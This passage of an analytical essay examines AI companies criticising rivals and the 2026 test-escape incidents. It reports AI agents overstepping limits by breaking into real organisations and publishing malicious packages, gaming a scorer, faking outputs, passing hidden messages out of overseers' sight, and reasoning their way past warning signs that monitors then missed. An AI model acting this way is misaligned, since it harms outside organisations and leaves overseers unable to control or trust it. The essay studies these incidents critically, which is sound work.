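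It is hard to compare how serious the two cases are. Deaths are worse than images, but whether ChatGPT caused any of the deaths is in dispute, while nobody seriously disputes that Grok made the images. In March 2026, The Next Web counted at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. In one, the family of 16-year-old Adam Raine alleges that the chatbot discussed methods of suicide with him more than 200 times. Both products were available to the public, rather than only announced.

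Altman could have cited a closer match from Grok's own record. Grok 4 gave a suicide method in the LessWrong tests of July 2025, and Ani's reported instructions fit badly with a warning against chatbots that pander to people. Both came before Musk's post and involve the same kind of failure that he attributed to ChatGPT. However, the tester was probing the model and was not in distress, and neither source links Grok to a death.

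In his posts, as these outlets quote them, Musk doesn't explain why readers should trust Grok more. He did say that a safe AI must be "maximally truthful-seeking", and perhaps he thinks Grok meets that standard better than ChatGPT does. But an AI shouldn't give suicide methods to a vulnerable user who asks for them, even if the answer would be truthful.

Altman's reply deserves the same scrutiny. His point about contradictory complaints is weaker than it sounds, because a chatbot can refuse too many harmless requests and still mishandle dangerous ones. The Autopilot comparison concerns another company's car software and has little to do with how a chatbot should treat a suicidal person. It would be unfair to turn the Grok charge back on Altman, even though OpenAI was still planning its adult mode that January. The Grok images were abusive because they sexualised real people who never agreed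 to it, which fictional erotica for adults does not do.

### Copying from models and copying from books

The copying dispute sets two American companies against several Chinese ones. Distillation means training one model on another's answers, which gives it some of the other model's abilities at much lower cost. Developers routinely distil their own models. In January 2025 OpenAI told the Financial Times it had seen signs that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese labs, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's abilities. Anthropic presented this partly as a safety problem, because a copied model may lack the original's safeguards.

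Many people found the complaints hard to take from companies that had trained their own models on other people's books and articles without asking. OpenAI had told a House of Lords committee that nobody could train a leading model without copyrighted material. The New York Times has been suing OpenAI since 2023. Anthropic had downloaded millions of books from pirate libraries, and in 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the authors' claims.

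The companies can argue that these are different acts. A customer who uses Claude or ChatGPT accepts terms that forbid using the answers to build a competing model. An author has no such agreement with an AI company and relies on copyright, which has exceptions. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), Judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on books was fair use, the American exception for copying that serves a sufficiently new purpose. An AI model's answers may have no copyright in the United States if no human wrote them, so the complaint about distillation rests mainly on broken terms and fake accounts. A distilled chatbot also competes directly with the one it learned from, while a chatbot trained on a novel doesn't usually replace that novel.

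Each of these distinctions has a weak spot. Many websites also have terms of use, and some forbid automated copying. Publishers argue that chatbots do replace them when people read a chatbot's summary instead of visiting the site. Alsup also held that fair use did not cover building a permanent library out of pirated books, so for those books Anthropic can't say that it got its material properly while the Chinese labs got theirs by deceit.

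Whether the critic did the same thing depends on the complaint. If the complaint is that a lab opened fake accounts to get around a ban, training on a public web page is not the same fault, and the company can make its case without embarrassment. If the complaint is that somebody took its work without permission and built a product on it, authors have been saying the same about OpenAI and Anthropic for years. If the complaint is about safety, the critic's own conduct doesn't matter, because who owned the books in the original model's training data doesn't affect whether a copied model without safeguards is dangerous.

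Before they made their complaints, the companies used copyrighted works to build products that millions of people use. They have at least defended this openly in court, but they have not explained very well why, fake accounts aside, it should be acceptable for them to learn from published text without permission but theft for someone else to learn from a chatbot's text.

### Verdicts

None of the four cases is a match on every question.

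| Case | Same act? | As serious? | Before or after? | Shipped? | Explained? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman on the "sexbot avatar", then erotica | Partly | Probably less | After | No | The plan, but not the earlier remark | Changed his position; never carried it out |
| Altman on Mythos, then GPT-5.5-Cyber | Partly | Milder restriction | Both | Yes | The restriction, but not the earlier remark | Inconsistent in rhetoric, less so in policy |
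| Musk on ChatGPT, with Grok's images | No; Grok 4's suicide answers are closer | Both grave, hard to compare | Before and during | Yes | No | A different fault, but a poor record for a critic |
| OpenAI and Anthropic on distillation | No for fake accounts; closer for pirated books | Disputed | Before | Yes | Yes, in part | Depends on which complaint they are making |

The second case depends more than the others on how one reads the original remark. If Altman was condemning all restricted releases, the answer changes from "partly" to "yes", and the verdict changes too.

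### Why a hypocrite can still be right

Even if Musk's record on safety were far worse than OpenAI's, ChatGPT could still be dangerous for some people, and their families would still need to know. Dismissing a claim because the speaker is guilty of the same thing is a fallacy called *tu quoque* ("you too"). It is tempting because it feels like an answer. Altman may well have been right about Grok when he brought it up, but readers learned nothing from that part of his reply about whether ChatGPT was safe.

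Likewise, if a sexualised companion was a bad idea in August 2025, Altman's reversal in OpenAI's October announcement did not make it a good one. If anything, the later warnings from the company's advisers are evidence that he was right in August.

It is sometimes fair to bring up a critic's own conduct, because it can be evidence about the claim itself. For example, the emails OpenAI published about Musk's for-profit plans bear on what the founders had promised each other. If Musk was himself proposing a for-profit, the promise he supposedly received to stay a nonprofit was probably less firm than he later suggested. A useful check is to imagine that a stranger with no record had made the same accusation. If the critic's conduct would still be evidence about whether the accusation is true, it is fair to raise it.

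Hypocrisy can also show how hard a standard is to keep. If every company that demands a precaution drops it under pressure, the precaution may be more burdensome than the critics admitted, or companies that keep to it may be losing ground to competitors. Neither possibility makes the precaution unnecessary, but a reader who wants companies to adopt it would probably do better to look for a rule that binds all of them, since more accusations are unlikely to make it easier to keep.

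### Why striking cases can't show how common this is

The cases of Altman and Musk can't show that AI companies usually do what they criticise, because nobody chose these cases at random. They became well known because someone noticed a contrast between what the critic said and did. When a company criticises a rival and then behaves consistently for years, journalists have no story to write. Anthropic mocked advertisements in chatbots in early 2026, and the press would widely report a decision to put them in Claude, but not another month without them.

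Some invented numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose developers make 200 public criticisms of one another and later contradict 10 of them, or 5 per cent. Reporters write about 8 of those 10, but only about 4 of the 190 cases in which the critic stayed consistent. A reader then sees 12 stories, two thirds of them about hypocrisy. If the companies instead contradict 100 of the 200 and reporters keep the same habits, the reader sees about 82 stories, 80 of them about hypocrisy. The true rate has risen tenfold, but the reader's impression of how often critics are hypocritical has changed only from "most of the time" to "nearly always".

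Let *p* be the share of criticisms that the critic later contradicts, *a* the chance that the press reports a contradiction, and *b* the chance that it reports a consistent critic. Contradictions then make up *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*) of the reported cases. When *a* is much larger than *b*, this share is high for almost any *p*, so we can learn very little about the true rate from the reported cases.

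People who talk a lot are also more likely to be caught contradicting themselves. If an executive makes 50 criticisms, and each has an independent 3 per cent chance of clashing with something the company later does for ordinary reasons, the chance of at least one clash is about 78 per cent. Altman and Musk give many interviews and post often, so one contradiction is weak evidence about their character, though a high rate of contradictions would be better evidence.

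To measure how often critics later do what they criticised, a researcher would have to start from the criticisms, not the reversals. They could collect every public criticism that the main developers made of a rival's safety in, for example, 2025, and decide what would count as the same fault before looking at what each critic did next. They would then follow each critic for the same length of time, because a company that spoke last month has had little chance to contradict itself. It would help to have two people judge the matches separately, because the result depends so much on how each act is described.

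They would also need to compare critics with companies that never criticised anyone. If 20 per cent of each group later released a model without a timely safety report, the critics would be no worse than the rest of the industry, although they claimed to be better. Even a careful count would miss what companies do privately, so it would probably understate the rate of internal testing failures and be more reliable for missing documents.

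## The test escapes of 2026 and what rivals said about them

Another reason failures in internal testing are hard to count is that the company itself may not know about them. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that models under test had broken into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic's earliest case had gone unnoticed for months, and in that time the company had published a claim that its newest model behaved better than its competitors' models. This differs from the cases of Altman and Musk, because Anthropic could not have been insincere about a fault it hadn't discovered.

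### From the first report to the last disclosure

Developers test how well a model can hack with "capture the flag" exercises, in which it has to break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The model works as an agent, carrying out hundreds of steps without a person directing it. It should stay inside a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be cut off from the rest of the world. Developers want to know the most the model can do, so they usually run these tests without the public product's safeguards, which leaves little to stop a model that gets out.

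On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, reported that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Hugging Face didn't know whose agent it was. On 21 July OpenAI said its own models were responsible. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) dates the attack to 9–13 July.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, traces the trouble back to May. Agents that were supposed to work alone had found a way to leave one another messages, and then a way onto the internet. An internal team saw signs of both in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July didn't know how significant the messages were. OpenAI cleaned up the affected system and restarted its tests, but within days the agents had a new message board and were back on the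 internet.

Anthropic began searching its own records on 23 July and published the results a week later in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents, involving three Claude models and three organisations. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic had told Claude in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the test environment, built by the outside firm Irregular, had a live connection that neither company knew about.

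In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and got into a database of customer records. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded, then broke into a security company. In a third, an unreleased research model broke into a company's systems and later stopped on its own. A fourth incident, from January, came to light in August.

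The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* covers two more cases. Meta said that one of its models had broken into a real company with the same name as an invented target, also in a test that Irregular was helping to run. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that an Anthropic model had created online profiles and used them to press a software developer to approve malicious code, but the developer didn't approve it.

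| Incident | Began | The company found out | The public found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents reach the internet during training | May | Partly in late May, fully after 19 July | August |
| Breach of Hugging Face | 9 July | 19–20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | April onwards | 23–24 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August | September |

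It is hard to say which company did worse. OpenAI took about ten days to notice the Hugging Face breach, and Anthropic took about three months to notice its April incident. But OpenAI had seen warning signs in May and carried on, while Anthropic hadn't been looking.

### What people said before Anthropic had looked

Early commenters mostly asked for facts. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, the competing lab that Murati founded. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a post in which he asked OpenAI for a detailed transcript. He wanted to know whether "the top-level agent" had known about the hacking or whether its subagents had drifted from its values. He also asked, "How did it rationalize its behavior?"

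Schulman works for a competitor, but his request carries little risk of hypocrisy because he made no claim about his own company. It would have been just as reasonable if Thinking Machines had had an escape of its own. His questions were also useful. In the first, he assumed that one agent was in charge of several helpers, but later reports described a stranger situation in which hundreds of separate agents had found each other.

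Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs a research centre at Georgetown University, also asked for far more detail. In August, after Anthropic's disclosure, The Philadelphia Inquirer quoted her as saying that both companies were "moving so fast that they are not taking the time to do things well". She supported the attempt to remove Altman in 2023, but she has no competing model to sell and applied the same explanation to both companies.

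Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, also had something to gain. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* describes how its chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked for radical transparency and $100 million for cyber defence. He also reposted comments praising a Chinese open model for defending the platform, although the model had actually helped to analyse the attack after it succeeded. Hugging Face's business benefits when open models do well, and it had a real grievance with closed ones, since Anthropic's models had refused much of the same work on safety grounds. This doesn't make the breach less serious, but readers should separate what happened to Hugging Face from the lesson Delangue wanted people to draw.

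Before any of this was public, Anthropic wrote in its June system card for Mythos 5 that the model "shows more aligned behavior than models from other developers". (A model is aligned if it behaves as its developers intend, including in situations they didn't foresee.) Anthropic did disclose in the card that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal. But by then at least one Claude model had broken into a real organisation, and nobody at Anthropic knew. Anthropic later said that all its incidents happened in tests it regularly runs before a release, so Mythos 5's own break-in may also have happened by then.

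The sentence in the card may still have been true of the tests behind it, but it reads as a general statement about behaviour. The incidents happened in a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about what was real and had no solution within its limits. Anthropic has since said that its tests had never covered that kind of situation. A buyer reading the card in June could not have known about that gap.

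### Anthropic's four differences

In its post of 30 July, Anthropic commends OpenAI for publishing its report, then states that the two companies' incidents are "otherwise quite different" and lists four differences. Each makes Anthropic look better by comparison, so they need the same checks as an accusation, even though none of them accuses OpenAI of anything. Two are accurate, if flattering, but the other two no longer held within six weeks.

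Anthropic's first point was that it had found the incidents itself, in a "proactive review", before the affected organisations noticed them. That is true and to its credit. The public might never have heard of these break-ins otherwise, so disclosing them was a statement against interest, meaning one that harms the speaker's own interests. "Proactive" is a little generous, though, because by Anthropic's own account it started the review in response to OpenAI's disclosure.

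The review was also incomplete. It relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts and missed a set of runs in which Claude also had internet access. Anthropic came across these in August while gathering files for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They included the January incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic therefore found three of the incidents after a rival's disclosure prompted it to look, and the fourth while preparing for an outside review.

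The second difference was that OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown software flaw to get out, whereas Claude used a connection that was already open. This is correct, and OpenAI's models clearly did something harder and more determined. But it is little evidence of Claude's restraint, because Claude might also have looked for a flaw if the connection had been closed. A month later, Anthropic itself wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its models had no need to hack their way out, "even if they had been inclined to do so", and admitted that it had been largely relying on a single layer of defence. In that respect, leaving the connection open was a more basic mistake than OpenAI's.

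Later experiments gave mixed results. Anthropic gave its models simulated tasks that they could finish only by probing or breaking the edge of a sandbox, and Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59 per cent of runs. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, however, none of the company's production models attacked, while a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat attacked in 38 per cent of runs. Anthropic designed the simulation and published results only for Claude models, so the results can't show how OpenAI's models would have done in the same test, though the two companies' models may differ here.

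Anthropic's third claim, which matters most, was that its incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs the test, an operational failure is a mistake in how people set something up, and an alignment failure is the model itself behaving in ways its developers don't want. Anthropic argued that it had told Claude there was no internet, so Claude assumed, "arguably reasonably", that real systems were part of the exercise.

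Details in the same post gave careful readers reason to doubt Anthropic's operational explanation on the day it was published. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real, and did not stop for that reason in any of them. Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing its package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then went back to believing it was in a simulation, partly because the systems showed the year as 2026.

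On 31 August Anthropic named two alignment problems as well as the operational one. The first was "motivated reasoning", meaning that the models may have interpreted evidence in whatever way let them keep believing in the simulation. The second was recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task. In September Anthropic withdrew its July interpretation, writing that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed". It had based those claims on the reasoning the models wrote out as they worked.

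The September assessment calls the first problem "biased reasoning" and tested that written reasoning in several ways. In one test, researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from its run in isolation, and the copies judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's written reasoning had clearly stated this at only about 1 per cent of its steps.

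The researchers also replayed parts of the run with stronger hints that the internet was real. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, it mentioned that possibility far more often than before, but it went ahead about as often. When told outright that it was dealing with the public internet, it did not publish the package by its original route, but in 22 per cent of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

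Opus 4.7, by contrast, accepted that the company was real but assumed that it had permission, and said so in 75 per cent of its answers. When the researchers asked who had given it permission, it admitted every time that nobody had. According to the September account, Opus 4.7 had also deleted a user's account and downloaded chat histories, neither of which Anthropic had mentioned in July.

The UK institute's incident also fits poorly with the July explanation. The model was again Mythos 5, and the institute had given it internet access on purpose. It still took unauthorised actions, even though there was no misconfiguration.

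The operational failures were still real. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to give up eight times, but the command to give up didn't work. When researchers gave the unreleased research model a permitted way to abandon its task, it always did so within four turns of finding that its target had gone offline. Better test software might well have prevented both break-ins.

Anthropic also disclosed a mistake that fits neither label neatly. It had trained one version of Mythos 5 with some exercises that reward a model for accepting failure, and another without them. Staff found the second version much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now believes that leaving out the exercises probably made the model behave worse. Anthropic didn't have to disclose this, and its doing so makes the rest of the September account easier to believe.

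The fourth difference was that Anthropic's most recent model stopped once it realised that its target was real, though only after it had broken in. When researchers replayed the run from that moment, the model backed off within ten steps in only 5.5 per cent of replays, and Anthropic now says the original outcome may have been lucky.

Anthropic doesn't know whether a model that carries on once is more likely to carry on again, and how bad that figure is depends on the answer. If every stretch of ten steps is an independent chance to stop, the chance of stopping somewhere in 20 stretches is 1 − 0.945²⁰, or about 68 per cent. If a model that carries on once will nearly always carry on again, the chance stays close to 5.5 per cent however long the run lasts. In either case, one run was weak evidence for a claim about progress. The July post warned readers against concluding much from three isolated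 incidents, but used one of them to distinguish Anthropic from OpenAI.

There is little sign that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone. It published a week after starting its review, hedged the claim about alignment and later corrected itself at length. But it didn't need to compare itself with a competitor so early in its analysis, and the comparison spread. *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* (Nolan, 2026) repeated both of the weaker claims the next morning, with attribution. People who read only the July coverage would still think that the models had made an honest mistake and that the newest one had known when to stop.

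### What the outside reviewers found

OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to study how its agents had behaved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's premises and analysed about 1,300 transcripts for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

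The agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring software worked. They could already produce the right answers by cheating, but they believed the software would also check how they had got them. Agents recognised that the break-in was unethical and outside their task, but joined in because it might help the group. OpenAI's version of the software did not check how answers were produced, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

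The agents also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained faked outputs, all of them small tests as far as the reviewers could tell. Greenblatt (2026) adds in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents were trying to fool the scorer and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

A possible reason, based on OpenAI's own figures, is that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test. Those tasks made up 93 per cent of the ones that came up on the message board. Anthropic's incidents had a similar cause, since several of its models had also run out of legitimate ways to reach their targets. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, points out that both companies blamed flaws in reinforcement learning, a kind of training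 that rewards a model for success and can teach it to cheat.

The contrast Anthropic drew in July is therefore weaker than the company first suggested, though the difference in scale remains. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together for days, while each of Anthropic's incidents involved models working alone, and Anthropic found no attempt by them to hide what they had done. By the tests used for Altman and Musk, the two companies had the same kind of fault, but OpenAI's was more serious.

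The outside review has limits that matter for judging OpenAI. The company chose the dates and agreed with the reviewers on seven questions, which did not cover the warning signs in May, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or its handling of the incident. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, and the reviewers could not run the model mainly responsible. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

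Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting reviewers in future. They say this affected some of their judgement calls, though they stand by their conclusions. Their report is good evidence about what the agents did between 7 and 13 July, but not about whether OpenAI should have caught them in May.

METR also agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts and to staff who may share confidential information. That investigation is the proper check on Anthropic's September account, which is still a company's description of its own models. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is a separate piece of METR's work, which assessed one section of a report that Anthropic had written in August. It used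 only that report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it asked for no redactions, so it would be a mistake to cite the review as an independent finding about the break-ins.

### What a company can say about itself

On 22 July, Anthropic could have truthfully said that it knew of no case in which Claude had broken into a real company. That would have sounded reassuring but given readers almost no information.

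To see why, let *p* be the chance that a given lab has had a test escape, and *q* the chance that it would have found and reported an escape if it had one. If the lab has reported nothing, the chance that it has had an escape is *p*(1 − *q*) / (1 − *pq*). Suppose *p* is one half. The chance is then about 9 per cent for a lab that would find and report nine escapes out of ten, but still about one half for a lab that has never looked, because its *q* is close to zero.

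Two reports suggest that *p* isn't small. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped a test or faked results. Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* says that recent evaluations suggest GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the Hugging Face attack, is particularly prone to cheating. A lab that disclosed nothing that summer may have had nothing to disclose, but readers can't assume so unless it says how it looked for incidents.

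How a company searches for incidents matters as much as whether it searches. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its review from 141,006 runs to about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as severe. It also checked whether one of its existing monitors, an AI system that reads transcripts after the fact, would have caught the Mythos 5 break-in. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's steps, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When researchers hid that reasoning from the monitor, the rate rose to about 50 per cent. A company whose monitor read the reasoning could therefore have searched in good faith and reported no incidents when there had been one.

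A lab that vouches for itself should say which records it searched, whether they included tests run by contractors, and who else has checked. Contractors' tests are easy to forget. Anthropic had spent the spring tightening its security but, by its own account, overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

A critic doesn't have to audit itself before pointing out a rival's failure. Schulman could ask OpenAI what had gone wrong without first auditing Thinking Machines, and Hugging Face's systems had been breached regardless of what Anthropic's files contained. But a company that says its own models behave better than a rival's, as Anthropic did in June, needs evidence about both companies. At the time, Anthropic lacked some of the most important evidence about itself.

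## What a company gains by criticising a rival

In July 2026, when Anthropic contrasted its test escapes with OpenAI's, the two companies were competing for the same customers and researchers, and both were preparing to sell shares. A favourable comparison helps a company in that position. The criticism can still be sincere, because a company that believes a rival is careless will often profit from saying so.

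### Winning customers

Most customers can't judge which of two chatbots is safer. Criticism of a rival gives them a reason to choose the critic's product without testing either one, and it works best when the fault is easy to picture.

Advertising was ideal for this. On 16 January 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would test ads in ChatGPT's free tier and its cheap "Go" tier, at a starting price of about $60 per thousand views, according to PPC Land. On 4 February Anthropic promised to keep Claude ad-free and released four commercials, two of them for the Super Bowl. Entrepreneur's *Sam Altman Rants About Anthropic’s ‘Dishonest’ and ‘Authoritarian’ Super Bowl Ads* describes one in which a man asks a chatbot how to talk to his mother, and it steers him to a made-up dating site called Golden Encounters.

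Altman replied on X that the commercials were funny but "clearly dishonest", because OpenAI's main principle for advertising ruled out exactly what they showed. "We are not stupid and we know our users would reject that," he wrote (Tom's Guide, *'So clearly dishonest'*). He also called Anthropic "authoritarian" and said it "serves an expensive product to rich people" (Ars Technica, *OpenAI is hoppin' mad about Anthropic's new Super Bowl TV ads*, 2026).

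Altman was right on the narrow point, because the commercial shows a chatbot bending its advice to suit an advertiser, and OpenAI had said it wouldn't do that. Anthropic was more careful in its post *Claude is a space to think*, though far fewer people read it than saw the commercials. The post concedes that some forms of advertising are better than others and that competitors "might reasonably reach different conclusions". It argues that even advertisements kept apart from the answers give a company a reason to keep people chatting, and that such incentives tend to grow once revenue depends on them. Nobody could have refuted this prediction in February.

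The campaign seems to have worked. Claude's daily users rose 11 per cent after the game, against 2.7 per cent for ChatGPT and 1.4 per cent for Gemini, according to BNP Paribas figures in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Claude Got 11% User Boost from Super Bowl Ad*. EMARKETER's *Super Bowl ad boosts Anthropic’s Claude 11%* notes that both rivals also advertised during the game, which makes the comparison fairer. Appfigures' *Claude's Super Bowl Bet Paid Off* estimates that Claude's downloads that week were 211 per cent above their mid-January level, while ChatGPT's fell by 2 per cent.

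Appfigures is too confident in crediting the whole effect to the Super Bowl. Anthropic and OpenAI had both released new models the week before, as Fortune (2026) reported, so a comparison with mid-January can't separate the effect of a new model from that of a new commercial. Claude also started from a much smaller base. If ChatGPT had 20 times as many users (an invented figure), its 2.7 per cent gain would be about five times as many extra people as Claude's 11 per cent. So Anthropic probably gained users without taking many from OpenAI.

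The campaign also has an innocent explanation. A company that thinks advertising corrupts advice would want people to know that its own product has no ads. But Anthropic earns its money from business contracts and subscriptions, so promising to stay ad-free cost it less than it would have cost OpenAI.

### Recruiting and keeping staff

Few people can do frontier AI research, and many of them worry about its dangers. If they come to believe their employer is careless, a competitor with a better reputation for safety can hire them.

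Jan Leike led OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems smarter than people. He left for Anthropic in mid-2024 and wrote that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman, 2026, *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem*). Anthropic gained a well-known researcher without having to criticise anybody. The simplest explanation is that Leike moved for the reason he gave. But his move shows other companies that a reputation for safety attracts staff, and criticising a rival is one way to build that reputation.

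A company also has to keep its employees, which may help to explain Amodei's attack on OpenAI's Pentagon agreement. The Pentagon wanted AI companies to allow "all lawful use cases", according to Platformer, while Anthropic wanted limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. On Friday 27 February, OpenAI announced its deal, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he was declaring Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The same day, Amodei wrote to all of Anthropic's employees, calling OpenAI's messaging "mendacious" and "safety theater" and many of Altman's comments "straight up lies".

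Anthropic's employees had just seen their company lose a government customer to a competitor that claimed to have kept its principles. They might have wondered why Anthropic couldn't win the same protections if OpenAI really had. Amodei gave them an answer in his message by claiming that OpenAI's protections were for show.

Amodei may also have been angry, and he had some grounds for suspicion. Platformer points out that no US statute addresses autonomous weapons, so a promise to stay within the law may rule out very little. Whether OpenAI's contract went further is a factual question that an accusation of lying doesn't settle. After the message leaked, Amodei apologised for its tone in a statement on 5 March and wrote that it did not reflect his considered views. That leaves it unclear which of the accusations he still believed.

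### Influencing investors

An investor thinking of buying shares in one AI company will usually look at the others. Doubts about a rival's safety can lower what investors will pay for its shares, because an accident or a government order could interrupt its sales.

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, an interviewer at the New York Times' DealBook Summit asked Altman about Anthropic's safety practices. "I don't know, and I think they also don't really know what we're doing," he answered, according to Katz (2026) in *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*. He added that a race "in the fog of war" was bad and that this was a time for more caution.

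The timing was very sensitive because banks usually set the price of new shares on the evening before trading begins, so some large buyers may still have been deciding. OpenAI was also seeking investors. The day before the summit, *OpenAI bosses shrug off Anthropic's IPO* (Dina, 2026) reported on its funding round at $1.25 trillion, which its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said had been unplanned. *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* (Randall, 2026) reports that in September Altman called a stock market listing for OpenAI "ill-advised". This made OpenAI look more cautious than Anthropic, which was going ahead with its own listing. By the summit, he said OpenAI planned to go public at some point.

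Still, the remark was mild. Altman didn't raise the subject. He claimed not to know, which is probably true, since neither company can see much of what happens inside the other. He also said that Anthropic didn't know about OpenAI. Vouching for a competitor's safety would have been stranger. Readers who saw only the headline may have thought he had accused Anthropic of something.

Altman also had less to gain personally than most chief executives. 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), a Chinese account of the Times' report, notes that he owns no OpenAI shares, though Brockman, who was on stage with him, has a stake worth at least $30 billion.

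Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion from the listing and another $26 billion privately, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), so any harm Altman's remark did was too small to notice. Before ringing the opening bell, Amodei told the audience that "an obsession with safety" had been in Anthropic's DNA from the start, which was at least as much a pitch to investors as Altman's remark was.

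### Shaping rules that cost rivals more

Much of the cost of obeying a safety rule is the same for large and small companies. If testing and paperwork cost $20 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.04 per cent of it on compliance, while one with $200 million would spend 10 per cent. A large company can therefore gain from a rule that it also has to obey. When an industry or its biggest members get regulation to serve their own interests instead of the public's, this is called regulatory capture. General warnings about dangerous AI can help bring it about even if they name no competitor.

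The accusation became prominent in September 2026, after Amodei published an essay asking developers to slow down. He promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees and urged other labs to do the same. He also asked the US government to mediate safety discussions between competitors or grant "a narrow waiver" from antitrust law to allow them. Altman said OpenAI would match the promise about evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). OpenAI and Anthropic were also reportedly planning a standards body with Google (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*).

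Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, called this "a cartel by any other name" in *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, which Cohere published the day after the essay. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to a few dominant companies writing them. His main comparison is with credit rating agencies. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission officially recognised three firms as bond raters and never published criteria for others to qualify. The three firms took payment from the companies whose bonds they graded, and later gave their highest grade to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis. He also cites European carmakers, who lobbied for a competition waiver in 1985, arguing that cars were too complex and safety-critical for them to give up control over who serviced them.

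The rating agencies are a good warning about evaluators who take money from the companies they grade. They are a weaker comparison for what might happen to small AI developers, because the closed list restricted who could rate bonds, not who could issue them. The carmakers are a closer comparison, because they used safety as a reason to control who could compete for repairs.

Gomez has a stake too, because Cohere sells AI to banks, telecoms companies and defence ministries, and benefits if they come to distrust Silicon Valley. Stelling and her co-authors also gave Cohere's safety framework the lowest score of the twelve they assessed. His post needs the same checks as any other criticism from a rival.

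Some people who have no competing model have said similar things. Zack Kass, a former OpenAI executive, said the large companies want "cartel-like policy", according to Information Age's *AI giants 'want cartel-like policy', former OpenAI exec says* (2026). An analyst told the Associated Press that the companies were using safety to build "a wall or a moat within this sector" (quoted by Mills). The report, ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), connects the warnings to the companies' political aims before the US midterm elections and to the money they and their investors stood to make from going public.

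Responding to the AP, an Anthropic spokesperson said the company had been calling for regulation for several years. Liz Bourgeois of OpenAI pointed out that her company had recently paused training of its most advanced models, and said that safety "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves". Anthropic's answer shows that it didn't invent its position for the listing, but a company can want a self-serving rule for years. OpenAI's answer is stronger, because a pause sets back the company itself and puts no burden on a smaller competitor.

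Amodei's policy proposals also count against the idea that he wants to burden small competitors with heavy costs. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* argues that his plan for transparency first and binding rules later is too slow for the dangers he describes. Someone trying to drive out start-ups would presumably want the expensive rules first. California's SB 53 also puts its main duties on large developers.

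Other conduct is harder to explain by safety alone. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it restricted customers from using the model to build competing AI. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, whose author used to work at Google Brain, accepts the limits on hacking and bioweapons but objects to this one because Anthropic itself had benefited from research that others published freely.

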